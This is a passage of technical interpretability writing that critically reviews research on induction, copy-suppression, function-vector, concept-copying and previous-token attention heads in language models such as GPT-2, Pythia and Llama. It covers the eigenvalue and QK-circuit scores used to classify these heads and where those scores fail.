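In pretrained models, Song and colleagues used attention patterns to choose the ten strongest previous-token heads and the ten strongest induction heads. Pairs of these heads had higher diagonal and subspace scores than random pairs. Shuffling the QK circuits among the induction heads only mildly reduced the probability of correct copying, while replacing them with QK circuits from random other heads reduced it significantly. These induction heads therefore look for much the same thing. However, the researchers had first used the diagonal score to screen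 out weakly matched heads, so the result may not hold for every head with an induction-like pattern.

In a second experiment, they extracted the main directions that the induction heads' QK circuits read on the key side, 50 of the 768 in GPT-2. Removing these directions from the keys of a quarter of all the model's heads greatly reduced copying accuracy, while keeping only these directions reduced it only slightly. This fits the failure of the single-component method on the same link, since the channel uses a small part of the residual stream but many more directions than one.

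### Why rotary encodings add a distance

With rotary position encodings, the comparison matrix for induction becomes

$$W(\Delta) = W_E^\top\, W_Q^{(2)\top} R(\Delta)\, W_K^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, W_E, \qquad \Delta = i - j,$$

where $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation for that distance. Suppose the query and the key are the same unit vector and lie in a single pair that turns by $\omega$ radians per position. Their score is then $\cos(\omega\Delta)$. In a common setup, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per position and the slowest by about 0.0001. At a distance of 3, a perfect match in the fastest pair scores −0.99, so the head would avoid the very token it should find. In the slowest pair, a match 1,000 positions away still scores 0.99.

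A $W$ computed without the rotation describes only a distance of zero, so its eigenvalues can all be positive even if the head fails to match at most real distances. Song and colleagues use this version for their main results. They found no significant differences when they repeated the measurements at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20, but this was in the toy model, where sequences were only 64 tokens long.

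The projection kernel avoids the problem because the rotation is applied after $W_K$ projects the residual stream, so the subspace that $W_K$ reads from is the same at every distance. But because the kernel leaves out the rotation, it can't show whether a query and key that match before the rotation still match after it. In many recent models, groups of heads also share one set of key and value weights, so all the heads in a group have the same K-side overlap, which therefore can't distinguish them.

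### A measure of dependence on distance

The invariant that Bento proposes uses the rotation itself as a source of information. It measures how much a head's QK matrix changes with distance. Writing $G(\Delta) = W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K$, it is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\Delta \in D} \frac{\lVert G(\Delta) - G(0)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert G(0)\rVert_F^2}, \qquad D = \{1, 2, 4, 8, \dots\},$$

with the distances running up to the model's context length. They double each time because the rotation speeds are also spaced by a constant factor. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's attention scores don't depend on distance at any of the sampled values, whatever the input.

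For a head that uses a single pair of coordinates in the simplest way, each ratio in the sum is $2 - 2\cos(\omega\Delta)$. With distances up to 4,096, a head that uses only the fastest pair has a $\rho$ of about 1.9, and one that uses only the slowest has about 0.02. An induction head has to recognise a match at any distance, so it should have a low $\rho$. Bento tested this in four models:

| Model | Rank correlation of $\rho$ with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads fall within |
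|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

These correlations are strong for a number computed from one head's query and key weights alone, but a low $\rho$ alone doesn't identify an induction head. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so about 307 are in the lowest 30% by $\rho$, and the ten strongest induction heads are only 3% of those. Duplicate-token heads should also have a low $\rho$, because they have to match tokens at any distance. The formula also doesn't show whether an earlier head has supplied the keys with information about the previous token.

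Bento calls a low $\rho$ necessary but not sufficient for induction. "Not sufficient" is clearly right, but the evidence doesn't establish "necessary". A head that can respond to position may not do so, and a head with a high $\rho$ could still perform induction if the distance-dependent part of its QK matrix acted only on directions that the residual stream rarely uses. These four models have no strong induction heads with a high $\rho$, but that is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the definition.

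The softmax problem described above also affects the invariant, because adding the same amount to every score in a row changes $\rho$ but not the attention pattern. Bento argues that weight decay discourages large components of this kind, which would make the problem smaller in practice.

Bento used $\rho$ to decide which heads of Mistral-7B to modify with YaRN, a method that adjusts rotary encodings so that a model can handle longer texts. Modifying every head raised perplexity on short texts from 7.6 to 19.4, while modifying only the half with the highest $\rho$ raised it to 12.9. This would be better evidence that $\rho$ picks out the right heads if the experiment had also tested modifying a random half, since modifying fewer heads would probably do less damage anyway.

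## Heads that attend like induction heads but write something else

Some heads in trained models attend to the same token an induction head would, but lower its logit instead of raising it. Others write a representation of the task in the prompt, or a word's meaning rather than its next token.

### How often attention and copying agree

Olsson and colleagues compared prefix-matching scores with measured copying scores in models with one to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. Heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, and the link was strongest among the heads that matched prefixes best. The distribution of scores was less sharp in the larger models. They don't give counts, so we can't tell what share of prefix-matching heads fail to copy.

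*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* places 7 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the top 5% on both scores. If the scores were unrelated, we would expect about 2.6 such heads (5% of 5% of 1,024), so the overlap is almost three times what chance would produce. This is a rough measure of how well the scores agree, and probably an underestimate, because heads that copy without matching prefixes take up some of the places in the top 5% for copying.

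Olsson and colleagues noticed a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores in their models with more than 16 layers. They called them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and did not explain them. The name is stronger than the scores justify, because a negative copying score can come either from a head that suppresses the attended token or from one that writes something unrelated to it.

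Ablations might have helped separate these cases, but Olsson and colleagues ran them only on models of up to six layers. An eigenvalue copying score near −1 would be good evidence of suppression, but a score near zero would leave the question open, for reasons given at the end of this section.

### Two ways to count induction heads in Pythia

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* classifies all 1,088 heads of five Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. It labels each head by its dominant attention pattern from the last word of prompts in a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target.

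Their main criterion for an induction head is that it attends to the earlier occurrence of the last word, which is the pattern of a duplicate-token head. The percentages they report for each model add up to about 27 such heads. They also tried the usual convention, in which an induction head attends to the word after that occurrence, here the target. By this convention, 100 heads have an induction pattern, defined as at least 0.15 of a head's attention on the target.

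The two classifications agree for 86.9% of heads, mainly because most heads do neither of these things. More than half of all heads, for example, attend mostly to the first token. Even so, about 140 heads change labels when the convention changes, five times the number classified as induction heads under the main convention.

The researchers also computed an OV copy score, though they did not use it to assign labels. For a source token $s$ and a target token $t$, it is the entry of the full OV circuit that gives the effect of attending to $s$ on the logit of $t$:

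$$u_t^\top\, W_{OV}\, e_s,$$

where $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of $t$ and $e_s$ is the embedding of $s$. They averaged it over 200 random pairs of tokens, and no score exceeded 0.12.

The 100 heads attend like induction heads, but this score can't establish how many of them copy, so it doesn't show that these models have no copying heads. If the two tokens in a random pair are different, the score averages off-diagonal entries, and a perfect copier, whose full OV circuit is the identity matrix, would score exactly 0. The score also has no fixed scale, because doubling a head's output weights would double it.

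The same 100 heads also had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in their layers did, so their weights fit the usual account of how induction heads find their target. They were concentrated among the connections that an automated search for the copying circuit kept under every condition tested. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the pattern were among those connections.

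The search discarded a connection if corrupting it barely changed the model's output probabilities. Corrupting a head that lowers the target's logit would also change those probabilities, so the search would keep that head just as it would keep one that raises the logit. A head's survival is therefore evidence that it matters for copying, but not that the head itself copies.

### Copy suppression

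The best-studied head that attends like an induction head but writes the opposite is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, or L10H7. It is one of the two heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* found writing against the names they attend to. McDougall and colleagues looked at what it does on ordinary text and called its behaviour copy suppression. It has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
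2. The head attends back to "love".
3. The head writes against "love", which lowers its logit.

This can help the model even though the head needs no information about the right answer. Suppose that, without the head, the model would give "love" a probability of 50% and "war" 25%, with the rest spread over other tokens. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, its probability falls to 27% and that of "war" rises to 37%.

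To see how often the head does this, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions it affected most, which accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, a token already in the text was one of the model's ten most likely next tokens before the head acted, one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

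### What the weights of L10H7 show

The full OV circuit of L10H7 has a strongly negative diagonal. McDougall and colleagues computed it with the first MLP layer's output as the embedding. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most when the head attended to it, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "that" and "the".

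In real text, the attended position also contains information that earlier layers gathered from the context, so the researchers checked the result on text resembling GPT-2's training data. Whenever the head gave more than 10% of its attention to a position, they computed the direct logit effect of what it moved from there. The attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.24% of these cases.

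The percentage from the weights counts every vocabulary entry once, while the percentage from text counts a token each time the head attends to it. The two are still close enough to show that the OV circuit is a good guide to what this head writes.

The head often suppresses related words more than the attended token itself. In 42% of cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of these cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The attended token was the most suppressed in about 36% of cases.

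The QK circuit shows what the head looks for. When earlier layers predict a token $t$, the residual stream contains something close to its unembedding vector $u_t$. The researchers therefore used $u_t$ as the query input and scored it against every possible key:

$$u_t^\top\, W_{QK}\, e'_s,$$

where $e'_s$ is the first MLP layer's output for token $s$. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the token itself. The head therefore tends to attend to a token that the model is about to predict.

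GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so a simpler possible explanation is that the head matches any token with itself, as a duplicate-token head does. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced $u_t$ with $e'_t$ as the query input, so that the query represented the current token instead of the predicted one. L10H7 then matched tokens with themselves much less reliably. A known duplicate-token head, head 0 in layer 3, did better with this kind of query.

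An eigenvalue copying score computed with the same embeddings would almost certainly distinguish L10H7 from an induction head. The score's numerator is the trace, which should be well below zero because nearly every diagonal entry is among the lowest in its column. How close the score comes to −1 depends on the rest of the matrix.

### Why the head passes for an induction head

On repeated random tokens, L10H7 attends like an induction head because other heads are doing induction. In the text A B … A, induction heads in earlier layers raise the logit of B at the second A by writing B's unembedding direction into the residual stream. L10H7's query uses that direction to match the key at B, so the head attends to the token after the earlier A without needing to compare the current token with the one before B.

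The two mechanisms behave differently on other texts. In "All's fair in love and", the current token has not appeared before, so an induction head has nothing to match, but L10H7 still attends to "love". Ablating the earlier induction heads should also lower L10H7's prefix-matching score. The QK trace could miss L10H7 because it measures only K-composition with previous-token heads, while L10H7 depends on what other heads have added to its queries.

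McDougall and colleagues propose that copy suppression also explains the anti-copying heads in larger models. They scored heads from several model families on repeated random tokens and on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Among heads that suppressed the copied token on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated. L10H7 ranked first in GPT-2 small on both tasks.

This correlation covers only heads that suppress on both tasks, so it leaves out any that suppress on one and copy on the other. It supports the view that some heads are general suppressors, but it can't show how many of the anti-copying heads are general suppressors.

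The weights of GPT-2 medium give further support. When the researchers repeated the QK calculation for all of its heads, two stood out, and both were among the three heads that wrote most strongly against the correct name in the John and Mary task. Suppression also appeared in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, but it was weaker. The researchers say they have no mechanistic account of suppression in large models.

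### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues then tested how much of L10H7's effect remains when it can do nothing except suppress copies. They placed two restrictions on it:

- **On what it writes:** they kept only the part of each vector that lowers the attended token's logit.
- **On where it attends:** they kept what the head moves from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with an average.

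They compared the restricted head with one whose direct effect they had replaced entirely with an average. For each, they measured how far the output probabilities moved from those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{restricted}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{average}}}.$$

The two restrictions together preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. The restriction on writing alone preserved 81.1%, and the restriction on attention alone preserved 95.2%. In the 1% of predictions that removing the head's direct effect changed most, the two restrictions together preserved 88.1% of the effect.

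The share explained falls to 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss on each token instead of the KL divergence. This is partly because the head raises the loss on almost as many predictions as it lowers it, and copy suppression explains these small effects in both directions less well. The test also isn't specific to suppressors. Many other heads in the last three layers kept more than half of their effect under the separate restrictions, although none did as well as L10H7 under both together.

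How strongly L10H7 will attend in a given text is less well understood than what it writes. The restriction on attention filters which tokens count but keeps the head's actual attention weights. When a stricter version recomputed those weights using only the unembedding direction of each earlier token, the share explained was 25%. Adding directions for related words and fitting two extra numbers for every vocabulary token raised it to 61%.

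### Factual recall or general suppression

The second suppressing head in GPT-2 small is head 10 in layer 11, or L11H10. It partly duplicates L10H7. Once L10H7 has suppressed a token, the model predicts that token less strongly, so L11H10 has less to respond to. Without L10H7, L11H10 suppresses more.

Researchers had labeled these two heads quite differently. Ortu and colleagues used prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". They found that the two heads made the true answer more likely than the false one, and called them factual recall heads. On such a prompt, a head that attends from the last "is" to "Indonesian" shows the induction pattern, because "Indonesian" followed the earlier "is".

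In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the heads suppress only statements that conflict with what the model has learned, or anything the model is about to copy. When the statement in the prompt was true, strengthening the heads could suppress the correct answer too, which supports general copy suppression.

They also reproduced the original effect. When the prompt contained the false statement, multiplying the heads' attention to the false answer made GPT-2 give the true one more often. The rate peaked at a factor of 10 and then fell, as the model increasingly gave neither answer. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads did not produce this trend. Replacing "Redefine" with other openings, such as "Repeat" or "This is true", changed the strength of the heads' effects somewhat but not which answer they favoured.

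The label "factual recall" was wrong because, in the original prompts, the token available for copying was always false. Measuring what a head writes on a single task can therefore mislead much as its attention pattern can. The OV circuit would have pointed to the right explanation. In the calculation from the weights, attending to "Indonesian" lowers the logit of "Indonesian" whatever the sentence claims. The head could treat a false claim differently only if it received a signal from earlier layers that the claim was false.

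Such heads are general only to a degree. Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads' effect varied between subject areas, and that heads in Pythia-6.9B, the larger of their two models, were more specialised.

### Heads that write a task

A language model can infer a task from examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it usually continues with "slow". Todd and colleagues found that certain heads write a representation of the task, called a function vector, which can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

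Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for such function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They used a score from Todd and colleagues:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as antonyms.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
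3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much the model's score for the correct answer rises.

The score comes from a causal test and uses neither the attention pattern nor the OV circuit. As a further check, they summed the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads and inserted the result a third of the way through the model. On prompts with shuffled answers, this restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia-2.8B.

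Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads by taking the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, which measures induction-style attention on repeated random tokens. A researcher who labelled the top 10% of heads by prefix matching as induction heads would therefore include many function-vector heads.

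The distinction matters because ablating the two types of head has different effects. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of up to 20% of a model's heads with averages and tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads, though removing induction heads was still worse than removing random ones.

Because some heads score well on both measures, they repeated the experiment but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model removing either kind of head had about the same effect.

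The results differed for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used to link induction heads to learning from context. This measure compares the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. So the heads that matter for learning a task from examples are not the ones that matter most for using a long text.

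### How induction heads turn into task heads

Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Heads that ended up as strong induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout training.

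Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for the fall in these heads' induction scores. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that a better one later replaces. Or the heads may still perform induction alongside something else, which spreads their attention more widely and lowers their scores. They favour the first explanation because removing function-vector heads that lack significant induction scores still hurts performance.

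That argument is weaker than it looks, because the experiment spared only the top 2% of induction heads. Typical function-vector heads, which attend more like induction heads than 90 to 95% of heads do, were still among those removed. The ablations show that the strongest induction heads are not responsible for the result, but they don't isolate heads with no induction behaviour.

Measuring the OV circuits through training could help to decide whether a head gives up induction or adds a second function. If it gives up induction, its eigenvalue copying score should probably fall along with its induction score. If it adds a second function, the copying score could stay positive and would then not distinguish the head from an ordinary induction head, even though the head's most important contribution to the model would be the task representation.

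### Heads that write a word's meaning

Some heads copy a whole word by writing its meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* calls them concept induction heads and identifies them with a test on words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which consists of "w", "ax" and "wing".

The test text starts with random tokens, the last of which might be "bar", followed by "waxwing", whose first two tokens are "w" and "ax". Then the random tokens repeat, and the text stops after the "w" that follows the second "bar". The researchers take a head's output at the second "bar" and insert it at the same position in a text whose first half they have replaced, so that the model has nothing to copy. If this raises the probability of "ax" after "w", the head's output must carry information about more than the next token. The head's concept copying score is the average rise over 1,024 names and other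 multi-token phrases. To find ordinary induction heads, the researchers do the same with random tokens and measure the rise in the probability of the next token.

In four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each, scores on the two tests were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked highly on both. A control experiment checked whether heads could also pass on a random token two places ahead. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real phrases, so these heads seem to copy meaningful units.

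The measured copying score would not detect this effect because it uses a head's direct logit effect, which can change only the prediction at the head's own position. In the test, the head writes at "bar", but the prediction after "w" changes. The head's output can reach that position only through later attention heads.

Attention is a weaker guide to these heads than to ordinary induction heads. In Llama-2-7B, the token copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with value-weighted attention to the next token, while the concept copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the last token of the word. Attention therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in token copying scores and 19% of the variation in concept copying scores.

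Some heads that copy concepts also attend to the next token on random text, with scores of up to 0.20, which would pass a threshold of 0.15 like the one in the Pythia study. When a word is a single token, its last token is also the next token, so both kinds of head attend to the same place and no pattern score can tell them apart.

### Copying without the exact words

Ablation separates the two kinds of head clearly in most of the models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes prompts that list ten words and then begin a matching list, which might contain their translations, synonyms or antonyms, or the same words again. In Llama-2-7B:

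| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without concept-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copy English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Unaffected | Accuracy falls |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by spelling or by meaning. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the effects of removing token-copying heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B. With only single-token words, the difference between translation and exact copying was smaller but remained.

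Without its top 32 token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would normally have repeated exactly. With the same number removed, Llama-3-8B turned a Python loop it was meant to copy into a one-line expression that built the same list.

Another experiment tested what the concept heads write. The researchers recorded the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them into a prompt asking the model to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", combining the meaning supplied by the heads with the language supplied by the rest of the model.

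Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads from one translation prompt into another had the opposite effect, changing the language of the answer but keeping its meaning. However, in both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also had by far the highest function-vector score, so one head may write both a word's meaning and information about the task.

### What an eigenvalue copying score would miss

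The eigenvalue copying score can identify suppression, but it's much less useful for heads that write tasks or meanings. A two-word vocabulary, "dog" and its French translation "chien", is enough to show the main cases. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the changes to the "dog" and "chien" logits, in that order.

| Toy head | Attending to "dog" | Attending to "chien" | Eigenvalues | Copying score |
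|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the exact word | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Raises every word with the same meaning | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 1 |
| Lowers every word with the same meaning | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −2, 0 | −1 |
| Translates in both directions | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Translates only from French to English | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0, 0 | Undefined |
| Writes only a task representation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | Undefined |

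The first two heads both score 1, so a perfect score does not show that a head copies tokens rather than meanings. The third head is a simple model of how L10H7 suppresses related words, and this suppression does not make the third head's score any less negative.

The last two heads have no score because the formula divides zero by zero. In a real head, small leftover effects on the logits would determine the score, even if they were unrelated to the head's function. If these effects behaved like a random matrix, the score would usually be close to zero.

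A score can also be computed from the wrong input. A concept head often reads the last token of a word, after earlier layers have combined the word's tokens into a single meaning. The embedding of "wing", even after the first MLP layer, contains nothing about "waxwing". A score computed from such embeddings measures how the head treats "wing" alone, so it could be high, low or negative and still be weak evidence of how the head copies words.

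A score near zero therefore has several possible causes. The head might copy some tokens and suppress others, convert tokens into different ones, write something only later layers can use, or depend on information the embeddings lack. Listing the tokens each column of the full OV circuit raises and lowers most would help identify the first two. For the others, researchers have to run the model and insert the head's real output into a different prompt, as they did to find the function-vector and concept heads.

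## Heads that attend to the previous token but write different things

The name "previous-token head" describes only where a head attends. Such a head might supply an induction head with the identity of the preceding token, help join the pieces of a split word, predict the next token directly, or pass information to a second head that carries it further. These jobs need different OV circuits, and a head can do the first one perfectly even if its eigenvalues show no copying.

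### What an induction head needs

For an induction head to find B in the text S A B C A, where S is the start token, a previous-token head has to write A's identity at B's position, in directions that the induction head's keys read. The previous-token head doesn't need to change any logits, because the induction head makes the prediction.

Copying A's embedding unchanged to B's position would work badly. Suppose the embeddings are unit vectors at right angles and the previous-token head has $W_{OV} = I$. Both "A then B" and "B then A" would leave the same sum at the second token's position, so a later head couldn't distinguish the two orders. In the text above, an induction head with a QK circuit of $4I$ would give B less than 2% of its attention. About 95% would go to the position the head is attending from, because that position matches itself on both of the tokens it holds.

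Writing in separate directions avoids this confusion, and the stream has room for them. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, and they believe that some of its subspaces are often reserved for tokens other than the current one. Song and colleagues propose the common bridge representation hypothesis, which holds that early and late layers connect through a shared subspace.

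### A useful head with only zero eigenvalues

A small example shows why the eigenvalue copying score can miss this job. Give each token $t$ two vectors: its embedding $e_t$, and a second vector $p_t$ that means "the previous token was $t$". All of these are unit vectors at right angles. Listing the $e$ directions first and the $p$ directions second, let the two heads have the circuits

$$W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

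The previous-token head's OV circuit maps $e_t$ to $p_t$ and $p_t$ to zero, so applying it twice gives zero. Applying it twice to an eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives $\lambda^2 v$, so every eigenvalue is zero. If the unembedding reads only the $e$ directions, the full OV circuit is zero, and the copying score is undefined.

The induction head's queries read $e_t$ and its keys read $p_t$. The product of the two circuits is

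$$W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 4I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which matches every token with itself. In the text S A B C A, B therefore gets 93% of the attention, as in the earlier example of a working induction head.

If this head writes $p_t - 0.01e_t$ instead of $p_t$, its full OV circuit becomes $-0.01I$ and its copying score becomes −1, the score of a perfect suppressor. The induction head's attention hardly changes, however, so a low or negative copying score is no evidence that a previous-token head fails to support induction heads. The example doesn't show how closely trained heads resemble this map.

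### Joining the pieces of a word

When a tokenizer splits a word in two, the first piece is the token just before the second. A head that combines the pieces can therefore attend to the previous token, as a previous-token head does.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, looked for both kinds of head in Llama 2-7B, using 1,000 sentences of web text. They classified heads by influence rather than attention weight. If a head moves a vector $z$ to a position, and the stream there is $y$ after the attention layer, the vector's influence is proportional to

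$$\max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. In a previous-token head, more than half of the influence comes from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. A subword-merging head has to meet three conditions:

- In at least 70% of cases, more than half of its influence on a later piece of a word comes from earlier pieces of the same word.
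- In at least 70% of cases, its influence on the first piece of a word is no more than 0.005%.
- It is not a previous-token head.

Almost all the previous-token heads were by far the most important heads in their layers. The subword-merging heads were in the lower layers and were also among the most important there.

The two labels differ in when a head is active, not in what it writes. A head that joins word pieces but is just as active between whole words would count as a previous-token head. The influence measure also ignores vectors that oppose the final result. In one dimension, if contributions of 4 and −1 add up to 3, the measure assigns the −1 no influence. A head that removes information from the stream could therefore seem inactive.

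Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested what the heads that join word pieces contribute. They took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2-7B and split each in two, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". To measure how well the model rejoined the pieces, they took the cosine similarity, near the end of the model, between the residual stream at the second piece and that of the intact word. "Poor" scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48.

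They then paired successful and failed words that share a second piece. They took layer 1's attention output at that piece from the successful run (layers are numbered from 0, as in GPT-2 small) and inserted it into the failed run. This moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word. Three heads together accounted for 39%. Nearly all of the effect came from the value vectors at the first piece. Swapping queries, keys or attention patterns made almost no difference, so the two runs differed in what the heads moved rather than where they attended.

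The heads' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the intact word's embedding, compared with −0.01 for the other heads, so they did not write the finished word. This makes sense because the heads read "po", which could begin many words. The MLP layer then combines their signal with the second piece. For words that share a first piece, such as "folder" and "food", swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the MLP output closed 53%.

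This experiment can't show whether the three heads are general previous-token heads or only join the pieces of split words. In a two-piece input, the first piece is the only earlier token apart from the start token, so both kinds of head would attend to it. In a control with ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", layer 1 attention also carried information between whole words, but it mattered less. Swapping its output closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

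Weights can also help find heads that join the pieces of a word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) computes how strongly each first-layer head in GPT-2 would attend from one token to another, such as from "iens" to "sap" in "sapiens". Heads with a clear diagonal in the resulting table of token pairs favour copies of the current token, so heads without one are better candidates. This analysis uses the QK weights, so it identifies heads that attend to the other piece of a word but doesn't show what they write.

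### Predicting from the last two tokens

A previous-token head can also change the prediction directly. In a one-layer attention-only model, this is its only effect, because there are no later heads to read its output. Elhage and colleagues found that their one-layer models tended to have a few heads that attend mainly by position, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one.

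Such a head could help to complete common phrases. After "once upon", it would attend from "upon" to "once" and raise the logit of "a". If it always gives the previous token a weight of 1, and we leave out the model's other heads, the logit of a token C after A B is

$$\ell(C) = f(B, C) + g(A, C),$$

where $f$ comes from the direct path $W_U W_E$ and $g$ comes from the head's full OV circuit. The head raises "a" by the same amount after "once more" as after "once upon". It is even less flexible than the heads that complete "keep … in mind", which can at least vary their attention to suit the current token. An MLP layer after the head could remove this limitation by responding to particular combinations of A and B.

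This job appears in the full OV circuit as large off-diagonal entries, such as the one in the column for "once" and the row for "a". The copying score would miss such one-way entries, but listing the tokens that each column raises most would reveal them.

### Reaching two tokens back

Two previous-token heads in different layers can together carry information from two tokens back. The first moves it from position $i-2$ to position $i-1$, and the second moves it from there to position $i$. This is V-composition, in which an earlier head's output enters a later head's values. Elhage and colleagues describe the pair as a virtual attention head with its own pattern and OV circuit:

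$$A^{(2)}A^{(1)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_{OV}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}.$$

If each head gives the previous token a weight of 0.9, the virtual head gives the token two positions back a weight of at least 0.81.

The attention patterns alone don't show whether the two heads together move any information from two tokens back. Suppose both heads have the zero-eigenvalue OV circuit from the earlier example. The combined pattern still points two tokens back, but the second head doesn't read the $p$ directions that the first one writes to, so the product of the OV circuits is zero and the pair carries nothing from that position. Either head could still serve an induction head perfectly. To move information two tokens, the second head would have to read $p_t$ and write it in a third set of directions.

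Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back. They suggest virtual heads may already supply any useful information from two tokens back. In their two-layer model, though, virtual heads of all kinds mattered little. To measure this, the researchers saved every attention pattern, then ran the model several times with the patterns fixed, limiting how many heads information could pass through in sequence. Allowing two heads instead of one reduced the loss only slightly. This test doesn't use composition scores, so the software error in those scores doesn't affect it. The researchers expect virtual heads may matter more in larger models.

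Busigin and Pinter also studied words split into as many as six pieces and found that the middle positions pass information on to the last one, which is some evidence of relaying in such models. A third piece added about three layers to the process, and each further piece added less than one. MLP layers may take part in this relay, so it may not be purely V-composition between previous-token heads.

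### L4H7, a hub that attends to its own position

Yamagiwa and colleagues applied the projection kernel to GPT-2 small and found that the output of head 7 in layer 4 (L4H7) overlapped strongly with the keys of many later heads. They call L4H7 an identity head, meaning that each token tends to attend to itself.

To find hubs, they matched each later head with the earlier head whose output overlapped most with its keys, and credited the earlier head with the size of that overlap. A head's outlet score for keys is the sum of its credits. They computed outlet scores for queries and values the same way. The inlet score works in the other direction and credits the later head that overlaps most with each earlier head's output. The table compares L4H7 with L4H11, the strongest previous-token head in the same model. The attention scores come from repeated random tokens.

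| Measure | L4H7 | L4H11 |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to its own position | 0.358 | Below 0.163 |
| Average attention to the previous token | Below 0.330 | 0.988 |
| Outlet score for keys | 263.9 (1st) | 191.9 (2nd) |
| Outlet score for queries | 129.3 (3rd) | Outside the top ten |
| Outlet score for values | 78.9 (3rd) | Outside the top ten |
| Inlet score for values | 228.1 (1st) | Outside the top ten |

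A researcher who looked for previous-token heads using only the outlet score for keys would wrongly rank L4H7 above L4H11. Judging by the attention patterns, L4H11 supplies later keys with information about the previous token, while L4H7 seems to supply mostly information about its own position. Still, "identity head" describes L4H7 less accurately than "previous-token head" describes L4H11. L4H7 gives its own position only about 36% of its attention on average, compared with 97% for L0H3, the strongest identity head.

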